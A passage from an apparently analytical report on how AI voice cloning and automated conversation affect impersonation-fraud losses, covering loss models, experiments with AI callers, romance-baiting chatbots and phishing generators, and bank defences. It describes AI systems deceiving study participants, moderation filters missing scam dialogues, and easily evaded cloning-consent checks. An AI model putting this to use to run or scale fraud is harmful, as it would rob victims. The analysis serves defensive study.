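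How much harm the voice added at Fideuram depends on what the criminals would have done without it. They had already sent a false message in Messina's name, forged papers and planned how to deceive the head of finance. They could have impersonated a lawyer Molesini had never met, as criminals had often done before. The voice added nothing to the loss if that would have worked equally well, but it added the whole loss if Molesini would have refused to go ahead without hearing someone he knew. The evidence made public so far doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

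The evidence that AI made a difference is stronger in the Arup case. The employee doubted the email until he saw several apparent colleagues in a meeting. Staging that meeting without AI would have been hard, because the criminals would have needed a convincing actor for every participant. Still, a confident phone call might also have reassured him, and the FACC employee seems to have been deceived without a meeting.

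A simple calculation also favours the AI side somewhat. Suppose that AI made no difference to the size of thefts, and that a complete list contained *m* frauds with AI imitation and *n* without it. The probability that the largest theft on the list used AI would then be

P = m / (m + n)

If AI played a part in 5 of 50 large frauds, for example, the chance that the largest was one of them would be only 10%. Cloned voices have been cheap for only a few years, so it is notable that an AI case already ranks near the top. But this argument works only with a complete list of large frauds, and none exists.

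The known cases are a selected sample, which could mislead in either direction. Companies have good reasons to keep frauds quiet. The public learned of the Fideuram fraud seven months after it happened, and Molesini had resigned in March citing personal reasons. Greig told the World Economic Forum that frauds like the one at Arup happen more often than many people realise.

A deepfake makes a theft more newsworthy. A company that loses €5 million to a plain email may get no coverage, while the Ferrari call became famous even though it failed. Victims may also prefer to blame impressive technology rather than weak procedures. Police counts suggest that confirmed cases were rare at first. A later reply from the Hong Kong Government lists only three frauds involving AI deepfakes in the first 11 months of 2024.

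Famous cases are particularly bad evidence of how often attempts succeed. The Ferrari call, the targets who didn't believe the fake Italian minister, and the thousands of companies in the US charges all suggest that attempts often fail with AI, as they did with the silicone mask. These examples don't show which method fails more often.

AI's effect may therefore show more in the number of large frauds than in the size of the largest one. The three Milan investigations involve about €121 million in thefts between February and May 2026, and in the US scheme a small group allegedly reached thousands of companies. Cloning lets a criminal imitate a different lawyer for every target, though each attempt still requires forged papers, a believable deal and somewhere to send the money.

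## Which step of a fraud limits the damage?

The alleged US scheme and the Fideuram theft took similar sums in very different ways. One group approached thousands of companies and mostly failed, while the other needed to persuade only a few people at one bank. A simple model covers both:

L = min(A × s × v × k, M)

- *L* is the loss, meaning the money that victims never get back over a period such as a year.
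- *A* is the number of attempts, or how many people or organisations the criminals try to deceive.
- *s* is the success rate, the share of attempts that end in a payment.
- *v* is the average payment.
- *k* is the share the criminals keep after banks have blocked or recovered the rest.
- *M* is the most they can launder in the period.

The "min" means that the loss is whichever is smaller, the money the criminals could otherwise keep or the amount they can launder.

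Suppose a group makes 10,000 fraud attempts a year and 0.2% succeed. The average payment is $125,000, close to the FBI's average for business email compromise, and the group keeps 60% of the money. Twenty victims pay $2.5 million, and the group keeps $1.5 million. Now suppose a voice clone triples the success rate. Sixty victims pay $7.5 million, and the group's share rises to $4.5 million. But if the group can launder only $2 million a year, the loss rises by a third instead of tripling, because banks can still freeze the other $2.5 million.

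The money that victims send still triples, so a count of payments would exaggerate what the clone had added to the loss.

The model's terms affect one another, although it treats them as independent. A group that makes more attempts will probably run out of promising targets, which lowers *s*. Larger payments may attract more scrutiny from banks, which lowers *k*.

### Why some scammers want to sound implausible

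The number of fraud attempts depends on what each one costs. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with this fraud.

Herley argues that sending the emails takes almost no work, but answering the replies takes a lot. If someone corresponds for two weeks and then becomes suspicious, the scammer has wasted two weeks of work. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so most of those who reply are unusually gullible.

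In Herley's model, a fraction *d* of the population would pay if a scammer pursued them. Each of these people yields a net gain *G*, and pursuing anyone else loses the cost *C*. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a successful scam brings in $2,000 and each conversation costs $20 in labour. Then *G* is $1,980, and the scammer needs at least one person in 100 to pay to break even. If each conversation costs 40 cents, one in 5,000 is enough.

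Scammers who can't profitably pursue everyone have to choose their targets, and they make mistakes. In an example from Herley, a scammer shown one good prospect and one bad one can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in 100 is a good prospect and a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, the scammer profits most by pursuing only 34% of the good prospects and 1.3% of the bad ones. The other good prospects escape because finding them would mean wasting too much time on people who won't pay.

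The same curve shows that if the cost of a conversation fell to one-eleventh and nothing else changed, including how easily people are deceived, the fraudster's best strategy would be to pursue 82% of the good prospects and 18% of everyone else. The number of victims would rise about 2.4-fold, and the number of people drawn into a conversation would rise more than elevenfold.

Low costs also make fraud less risky for a beginner. Herley gives the example of a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. The scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before anyone pays. At 40 cents an attempt, the same budget would cover 25,000 attempts and yield about 25 victims.

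Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps inexperienced scammers send most of the Nigerian emails and earn very little, while a few better-written emails bring in most of the money. This would undermine Herley's explanation of why scammers say they are from Nigeria, but the arithmetic of costs doesn't depend on that explanation.

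Herley also suggests wasting scammers' time on purpose, by adding people who seem promising but will never pay. *Game of Phones* (2026) explores an automated version, in which AI bots keep phone scammers talking, though only in simulations where language models play both sides. The tactic works by making scammers spend more time on failed attempts, so it would be much less effective against a scammer whose side of the conversation was automated.

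### Money mules as the scarce resource

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) addresses the laundering limit, *M*. It argues that stolen bank passwords are plentiful and worth little because criminals lack people to move the money.

The argument starts from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50. Suppose that anyone with a password could make an untraceable, irreversible transfer. Dishonest customers could then send their own money to themselves, deny having done so and claim it back from the bank. Banks would soon go broke, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password. A thief who moves money with a stolen password therefore can't easily keep it.

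Money mules solve this problem. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who believes this is part of a work-from-home job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 abroad, in person and with a signature. When the victim complains, the bank takes back the $9,000. The victim has then lost nothing, and the thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule, who is left in debt for that amount.

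Florêncio and Herley also cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled only one transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000. At that rate, laundering the $2 million in the earlier example would take more than 200 mules. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank passwords a year, and the networking company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for each available mule.

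Criminals offered stolen account details for no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts, which also suggests that emptying an account was much harder than getting into it. But these were asking prices on anonymous forums, and Florêncio and Herley know of no published report of an observed sale.

Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to thefts from American consumers, so their argument needs some changes to apply to impersonation. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) reports Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their own losses. Even so, banks often recovered the money. In five business thefts that Florêncio and Herley list from Krebs's reporting, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen, which would make *k* only about 0.2.

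An impersonator has an advantage over a password thief because the victim approves the payment. The bank receives a genuine instruction from the account holder, so it has less reason to stop the payment and a weaker case for reversing it. The criminals still need an account to receive the money, but it needn't belong to an individual mule. Rimasauskas received more than $120 million from Google and Facebook through accounts in the name of a lookalike company. At $10,000 per mule, moving that much would have taken more than 12,000 mules.

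Cryptocurrency has probably loosened the limit further. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that over four years criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. The shortage of money mules is therefore still a good explanation of why a small group can't make full use of a better voice clone, but it applies less to a large organisation with company accounts and its own launderers.

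### An AI that makes the phone calls

Experiments on automated deception mostly measure how often an attempt succeeds and how much it costs. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that holds an entire telephone conversation without a human operator. ViKing transcribes what the other person says, composes a reply with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and speaks it in a ready-made artificial voice, not a cloned one.

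The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each had a sheet of fake company information, some of it confidential, and took three calls, two of them harmless. In the third, the AI posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number.

124 participants (52%) gave away the information the caller wanted. The rate depended heavily on how much warning they had received. It was 77% among the 60 who were told only to be professional, and 33% among another 60 who had heard that criminals had already targeted the company by phone. Many of those who didn't disclose the information ended the attempt without openly refusing, by offering to pass the caller to a colleague or asking for an email.

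The 52% estimates one part of *s* and is probably too high. The participants had nothing to lose, and some may have thought that a helpful secretary was supposed to answer. Giving out a password is also different from making a payment. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have.

The cost estimate is more useful. A fraudulent call cost about 39 cents on average, most of it for the artificial voice. Dividing that by the success rates gives about 50 cents per disclosure from people who got no warning and $1.16 from those who got the strongest warning.

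The voice seems to have mattered only modestly. After learning that the callers were artificial, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges, yet more than half of all participants had disclosed the information. People who found the voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose it, with a correlation of about 0.2. The realism may have persuaded them, or people who had been fooled may have rated the voice more highly afterwards.

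### An AI that builds trust for a week

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could befriend the victim. They told volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, for a study of how relationships form online. One of the two was actually an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night.

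On the seventh day, the AI partner and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human did. They also reported trusting the AI more, and one called the conversation "almost addictive". At least 70% of their messages went to the AI.

The app stands in for a victim agreeing to use a fake investment platform, so the study again measures part of *s*. It improves on ViKing by including a human comparison and using participants who didn't know that anyone was trying to manipulate them. But the difference between the AI and human results is about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six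 hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the study can't show how many people would have ignored the first message.

AI companies could make such attempts harder by blocking the conversations, but the messages are just friendly until somebody asks for money. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, ran three existing moderation tools on them, and found that the tools didn't recognise the scams. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons.

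### AI-written phishing emails

In spear phishing, the attacker writes each message for a particular recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that researches a person online and writes the email without human help. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for both human experts' emails and fully automated ones, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

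These figures suggest that AI had caught up with experts, but the groups were small. If each had about 25 people, the margin of error on a rate of 54% would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that the tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. This matters for Herley's model too, because a scammer who knows more about people can waste less effort on the wrong ones.

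In a much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between AI and human experts. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, they emailed about 7,700 addresses at a university as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24.2% |
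| Same email to everyone, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Same email to everyone, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The AI's emails were less than half as effective as the researcher's. One reason may be that Czybik and colleagues used fairly small open models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid detection. People with the most material about them online were the least likely to click, apparently because these models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

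But the AI made up for its lower success rate with many more attempts. The researcher needed seven minutes for each email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI took 45 seconds and cost about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. It produced 330 clicks against the researcher's 24. The increase in *A* could easily affect total losses more than the lower *s*.

The trial probably gives a more realistic click rate than the smaller one because the recipients were reading their normal work email. They had been warned to expect phishing, which may have lowered the rate. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, though in a separate check the filter caught only one of 3,949. As in the smaller trial, a click is only the first step towards a loss.

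Personalisation was already cheap before these trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an automated spear-phishing attempt cost 34 cents and an ordinary phishing attempt 25 cents. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious when they were more personalised. These ratings help explain why people click, but they don't provide a value for any term in the model.

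None of these experiments measures the average payment, the share that criminals keep or the amount they can launder. These are hard to measure because ethics rules forbid researchers from stealing people's money. As a result, a high success rate in an experiment can't be turned into an estimate of losses without other evidence.

### How scam compounds use labour and AI

Some of that evidence comes from the organisations that run romance-baiting scams. Many operate from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers send messages under threat of violence. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, most of them trafficking survivors, and five scam victims.

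In one fraud division in Myanmar, 87% of the about 300 staff found targets and built trust. The other 13% persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money, managed the operation and ran the technology. Most of the labour therefore went into scripted conversation, the part a language model can most easily take over.

The compounds also filter their targets, much as Herley's model predicts. Workers have to find out a person's age, job, family situation and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. It drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If conversation took much less human labor, fewer of these people would be safe.

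All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. At least three quarters described face-swapping in short video calls meant to prove that the invented person is real. Some organisations have technical teams that build their own deepfake tools. Because the person doesn't exist, the face only has to match photographs the victim has already seen, which is much easier than imitating a colleague the victim has known for years.

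Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a language model. This limits the marginal harm of automation, since a group that would otherwise pay normal wages gains far more from an AI caller than one that pays its workers almost nothing.

Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids to push the compounds towards automation anyway. They think people will keep handling the last stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, for longer. Managers give this stage to their most skilled staff because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI brought ten times as many victims to that stage, the number of skilled staff could limit how many of them lose large sums.

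### When better impersonation matters more than automation

Better impersonation alone can raise losses substantially when payments are large and victims refuse mainly because they doubt who is speaking. In the first example, calls would cost $200,000 a year at $20 each, a small part of the $1.5 million the group keeps. Automating them would save some of that money but wouldn't increase the loss unless the group used the time saved to approach more companies. A clone that tripled the success rate would bring in as much as $3 million more if the group could launder it. The Fideuram case fits this pattern, since €95 million would easily justify a few days of human effort.

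The gain from a better voice clone also depends on how often doubt about the caller's identity stops a payment. If only a tenth of failed attempts fail for that reason, a perfect clone can make at most that tenth succeed, and some of those may still fail at a later step. This could still be a large relative increase in successful frauds if few attempts would otherwise succeed.

For small frauds against large numbers of people, automation matters more. Suppose again that one attempt in 500 succeeds, but each success brings in only $2,000, so the average attempt brings in $4. If each attempt costs $20, the fraud loses money, and a better voice would have to raise the success rate fivefold to break even. At 40 cents an attempt, it makes a profit of $3.60 even if the calls are no more persuasive. A million attempts would take $4 million from 2,000 people who would otherwise have lost nothing.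 ViKing's results suggest that a stock voice might be good enough for some of these calls.

Scam calls that imitate a relative in distress fall between the two. The voice has to resemble a particular person, so the criminals need a recording for each family, but the payments are too small to justify much human labour. Cheap voice cloning would be more useful to criminals who also had an automated caller, and an automated caller would be more useful to those who could clone voices cheaply.

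Neither improvement helps a group that is already laundering as much money as it can. Automated conversation might raise that limit, though, because criminals recruit money mules by persuading them that a job is real. An AI that can befriend investors could also interview applicants for a fake job, but a perfect copy of a finance director's voice would be of little use for that.

Automation therefore seems more likely than better impersonation to raise total losses, though better impersonation is more likely to make a single theft possible. This weakens the case that one narrow capability can cause large aggregate harm, because a system that chooses targets, talks to them for weeks and recruits money mules has several capabilities and a good deal of agency, even if it uses them only for fraud.

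## What keeps losses from rising as impersonation improves?

A perfect copy of someone's voice would fool the listener, but the money might still not reach the criminal. Most defences against payment fraud involve confirming the request by another route, checking the receiving account, delaying the payment or recovering the money afterwards, and none of these requires anyone to recognise a fake.

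| Defence | Where it acts | Would a perfect imitation defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Persuasion | No, unless the criminal controls that number or talks the employee out of calling |
| Second approver | Persuasion | Sometimes, if the approver trusts the same voice or the first employee's word |
| Voice or face recognition | Persuasion | Yes |
| App notifications and passkeys | Contact and persuasion | No, but a convinced victim may ignore a missing notification |
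| Payment delay | Receiving the money | No, but the criminal can use the time to keep the victim convinced |
| Confirmation of payee | Receiving the money | No, but the victim may dismiss a warning |
| Recall of transfers | Laundering | No, but a convinced victim will report the fraud late |
| Bank liability | Receiving and laundering | No |

### Checking who is asking

Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, recommends confirming any sensitive request through a separate channel, such as a phone number registered in advance. Calling that number reaches the real executive, however good the imitation is. Xavier argues that an impostor would struggle to deceive someone through two channels at once, but this is true only if the employee chooses the second channel. In the Arup case, the criminals arranged both the email to the employee and the video meeting that followed.

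A second approver needs the same independence. Fideuram's head of finance couldn't provide it, because the criminals had deceived him too. The back office that stopped a $2.85 million transfer at a New York investment bank was apparently more independent.

Some newer checks rely on a device instead of a voice or a code. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that major banks in Singapore now send a notification through their app when they call a customer. A cloned voice can't produce that notification. In July 2026, the country's national digital identity service also introduced passkeys, which let people log in with their own device, so they have no password to read out to a caller.

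One-time codes are weaker because a caller can persuade someone to reveal them. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body, describes criminals doing this to use stolen cards. But it credits the codes and related checks with reducing the average loss per case of card fraud, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

British losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, even though banks that identify callers by voice seem the most exposed to cloning. UK Finance calls voice recognition software an effective defence, though it adds that fewer people now bank by telephone. Criminals evidently weren't using cloned voices to empty many British accounts by telephone in 2025, but that may only be because they had easier methods.

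### Stopping the payment

Confirmation of payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. It works well against a criminal who poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details, because the account probably won't be in the solicitor's name. It is much less useful if the criminal's story explains why the money should go to an unfamiliar company. Evaldas Rimasauskas's lookalike company would probably have passed a name check too.

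Delaying a payment gives the victim time to have doubts or mention it to someone else. Singapore's banks have added obstacles to large withdrawals from accounts with high balances and are introducing waiting periods for other risky actions. A short delay might not have saved Arup, whose employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact.

### Getting the money back

Since 2018, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team has asked banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. In the earlier model of fraud losses, freezing money lowers *k*, the share of payments that criminals keep. Fideuram's recovery of more than half its money had the same effect.

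The 58% doesn't apply to fraud in general. The team acted on fewer than one in 250 of the complaints the FBI received, and the money it froze equaled about 3% of all reported losses. It probably handles mostly cases that victims report quickly, while the money is still in a bank. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which is much harder to recall.

Freezing one account can also protect later victims. In March 2025, the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from someone buying a property. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer. The criminals had persuaded the city to pay, but they also needed an account that had not been frozen.

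### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. Previously, the loss usually fell on the victim, who was another bank's customer.

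The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases over the first 18 months. The nearest figure for 2024 is 61%, although it covers a wider range of payments. A common objection to such schemes is that people will take less care if they expect a refund. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for insufficient care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. But the rejection rate depends on how firms judge their customers, so it is only indirect evidence of how careful customers are.

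A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and it reduces fraud only if the banks respond by stopping more of it. An independent review for the regulator concluded that they had, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73 million. That figure must be relative to what losses would have been without the reimbursement rule, because recorded losses through Faster Payments, the main system the rule covers, rose from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025.

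The rule wouldn't have helped Arup or Fideuram even if they had paid from British accounts. It covers only payments within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Losses through international transfers rose from £26 million in 2023 to £70 million in 2025. Which? (2026), a British consumer group, blames increasingly sophisticated AI scams for the rise in transfers outside the scheme, but the figures don't record whether anyone used AI. Criminals may also have moved to payments that banks have less reason to stop.

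### Four countries with the same technology

Criminals could use the same AI tools against people in any rich country. If better imitation were enough to increase losses regardless of local defences, losses should have risen in all these countries, especially since about 2023, when convincing voice clones became cheap.

| Country | What the figures cover | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
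|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Internet crime reported to the FBI | $6.9bn | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | +67% |
| United Kingdom | Authorised push payment fraud | £583m | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m | +25% |
| Australia | Scam reports from five sources | A$1.8bn | A$3.1bn | A$2.7bn | A$2.0bn | A$2.2bn | About −20% |
| Singapore | Scams reported to police | S$632m | S$661m | S$652m | S$1,112m | S$913m | +40% |

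The differences are large, so something other than the technology must strongly influence total losses. But the table doesn't show that payment rules caused them. The FBI's figures include data breaches and ransomware, for example, while the British ones include only payments that customers authorised. A country where losses grow more slowly can also still lose more per person. Singapore lost about S$150 per resident in 2025, nearly twice the American figure of $61 after currency conversion.

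Australia has the best trend, but the cause is less clear than in some other countries. *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, from the national consumer regulator (ACCC), reports that losses were 29.7% below their 2022 peak, although they rose by 7.8% in 2025 while banks were introducing confirmation of payee. A new law imposing anti-scam duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms can't explain the earlier fall, because Parliament passed it only in February 2025, and a year later the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* described it as still "gathering dust".

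Blocking scam calls before they reach anyone may be part of the explanation. *Targeting scams* (National Anti-Scam Centre, 2026) reports that Australian telephone companies have blocked more than 2.8 billion scam calls since a code of practice began in 2020. Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, received 74% fewer reports of phone call scams in 2025 than in 2021. Blocking acts on the third step of the attack chain, making contact, so a more convincing voice doesn't help a caller whose call is blocked.

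Singapore's large swings in losses come partly from a few cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* (2025) attributes S$238 million of the 2024 losses to four cases. Without them, the 2024 total would have been about S$875 million, and losses would appear to have risen slightly in 2025 instead of falling by 18%. That comparison isn't fair either, because it leaves out the largest cases from only one year. But the number of scams also fell by 28%, which four cases can't explain.

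The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* lists many anti-scam measures introduced that year. A law that took effect in July lets the police restrict the bank accounts of victims who still believe the scammer. In October the authorities began limiting known money mules' access to banking services and phone lines. Losses fell from S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to about S$413 million in the second, and were almost unchanged at S$411 million in the first half of 2026. The timing is consistent with the new rules having reduced losses, but Singapore introduced so many measures at once that nobody can separate their effects.

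Unlike Britain, the United States has no national rule requiring banks to refund people who were tricked into sending a payment. This may have contributed to the steep rise in American losses, but so may the growth of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which accounted for $7.2 billion of the FBI's total in 2025.

### Frauds that depend on a false identity

National fraud totals mix frauds that need a convincing impostor with many that don't. UK Finance's figures allow a better test because they separate two kinds of authorised fraud. In "malicious redirection", a criminal receives money that the victim meant for someone genuine, or sent on instructions that seemed to come from their bank, the police or an employer. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but the goods, investment or relationship is false.

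British losses from malicious redirection fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025, while malicious payee losses rose from £262 million in 2023 to £437 million in 2025. Better voice cloning should have helped redirection most, so these figures are fairly strong evidence that British defences held against impersonation up to 2025. UK Finance points out that name checks and payment warnings are more useful against redirection, because someone who trusts an investment company will probably pay it despite a warning.

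Britain's banks already had checks that didn't rely on a familiar voice when voice cloning became cheap, and those checks kept working as the cloned voices improved. Losses had started to fall before cloning became cheap, so the banks can't have added the checks in response to damage from AI.

CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as a senior executive, would be the most natural use for a cloned voice. British losses from it fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million across 197 cases. Numbers this small can change quickly, because a single theft the size of Arup's would be more than three times the annual total.

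Singapore has already had such a reversal. Losses from business email compromise fell by 60% in 2025, but they reached S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. The number of cases rose by 68%, and the average loss rose from about S$125,000 to S$219,000. The police list "digital manipulation" among the methods but don't say how often criminals used it. A few large thefts might account for much of the increase, but it is still the clearest sign in these national figures that defences against corporate impersonation could be becoming less effective.

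In Britain, partial figures for 2026 don't show a fall from 2025. Refunds under the mandatory scheme reached £72.6 million in the first quarter, the most since the scheme began. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments started through third-party apps and websites, found that the value of fraud fell slightly that quarter but stayed above the previous year's level.

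### Safeguards at voice-cloning companies

Voice-cloning companies could stop some frauds much earlier by refusing to copy people without their consent. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six companies' products. Its staff easily cloned a voice from public recordings with the products from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which only asked users to tick a box confirming they had the right to do so. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI required the user's first clone to come from audio recorded live. These two checks take more effort to evade, but someone could try to pass either by playing suitable audio from another device.

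In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but gave access only to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to authorise access to accounts. A year later it still hadn't released Voice Engine to the public. It has since offered custom voices to eligible business customers, who must upload a recording of the speaker giving consent.

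OpenAI's caution probably kept one good tool away from fraudsters, but other tools were available. ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning when OpenAI made its announcement, and anyone could download free models. Once someone has a model on their own computer, its developer can't check for consent, close the user's account or see what they produce. Resemble AI, one of the two stricter companies in the Consumer Reports test, released a free cloning model called Chatterbox a few months after the test. Chatterbox adds an inaudible watermark to its output, but a user who controls the code can remove that step.

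Safeguards at commercial services may help while free models are worse or harder to use. Müller and Choong's players caught a smaller share of the fakes from commercial services than of fakes overall, so forcing criminals to use cruder tools might expose some of their fakes. These safeguards will help less as free models improve, and they do little against live voice conversion, which NCC Group's testers ran on a laptop.

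### Whether institutions adapt fast enough

The British figures for redirection fraud support Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions. They also suggest how institutions can keep pace with a technology that changes every few months. If a bank's name check doesn't rely on voice, the bank has to introduce it only once and doesn't have to improve it each time a voice model improves.

Banks can take years to make that one change, though. Britain's largest banks introduced confirmation of payee in 2020, but at the end of 2025 nearly a fifth of Australia's customer-owned banks still hadn't. Criminals can meanwhile concentrate on the countries, banks and payment types with the weakest checks. The growth in British losses through international transfers may be an example.

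Companies outside banking may be slower still. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents, and estimated that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000. This is weak evidence about fraud, because a finance department can require callbacks without the company mentioning AI in its annual report. But most of the defences that work against a perfect voice imitation are company procedures, and outsiders can't easily tell whether employees follow them.

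Adaptation has therefore been fast enough to prevent a general surge in impersonation losses, at least in Britain up to 2025. But some organisations that can send tens of millions on one person's instructions are still not protected, and a few of them can suffer very large thefts while national totals remain stable.

### What stronger checks cost

Even an accurate check stops many genuine payments, because fraud is rare. In 2025, British banks recorded about 486,000 fraudulent Faster Payments out of roughly five billion, or about one in 10,000. Suppose a check stops 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly stops only 0.1% of genuine ones. Out of ten million payments, it would stop 900 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 genuine ones. Most people would lose only a few minutes, but someone waiting to complete a house purchase could lose much more.

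Restrictions on money mules can also hurt people criminals recruited with fake jobs. By February 2026, Singapore had placed 550 money mules under restrictions that can include losing access to digital banking, cash machines and card payments.

Checks designed to defeat deepfakes can shut out people who can't see well enough to complete them. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people and analysed 219 Reddit posts about proving one's identity to American government services. Many systems require a selfie, a photograph of a document or a "liveness" test in which the user follows visual instructions. People who can't do this alone may have to give a relative or a stranger their personal details, which creates a new opportunity for fraud. The study is too small to show how many people this affects.

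In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, stopped accepting identity checks by phone for many services. People had to verify their identity online or at an office, while the agency was closing dozens of offices. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. After protests from disability advocates, lawmakers and AARP, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Ending phone checks would have made a cloned voice useless for impersonating claimants, but too many of the people the agency serves had no other practical way to reach it.

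## Do other single capabilities carry more danger than impersonation?

Banks can often limit the damage from even a perfect impersonation, because the stolen money has to pass through accounts they control. Other capabilities may leave defenders with less control. Sotala's three candidates for crucial capabilities were cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation, and researchers have now tested AI in all three fields. Useful points of comparison with impersonation are what the AI still needs people to supply, how large a single event can be, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and how fast defenders can respond.

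### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Breaking into a computer through its software usually takes two skills: finding a flaw and then developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first.

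*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the two skills separately. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

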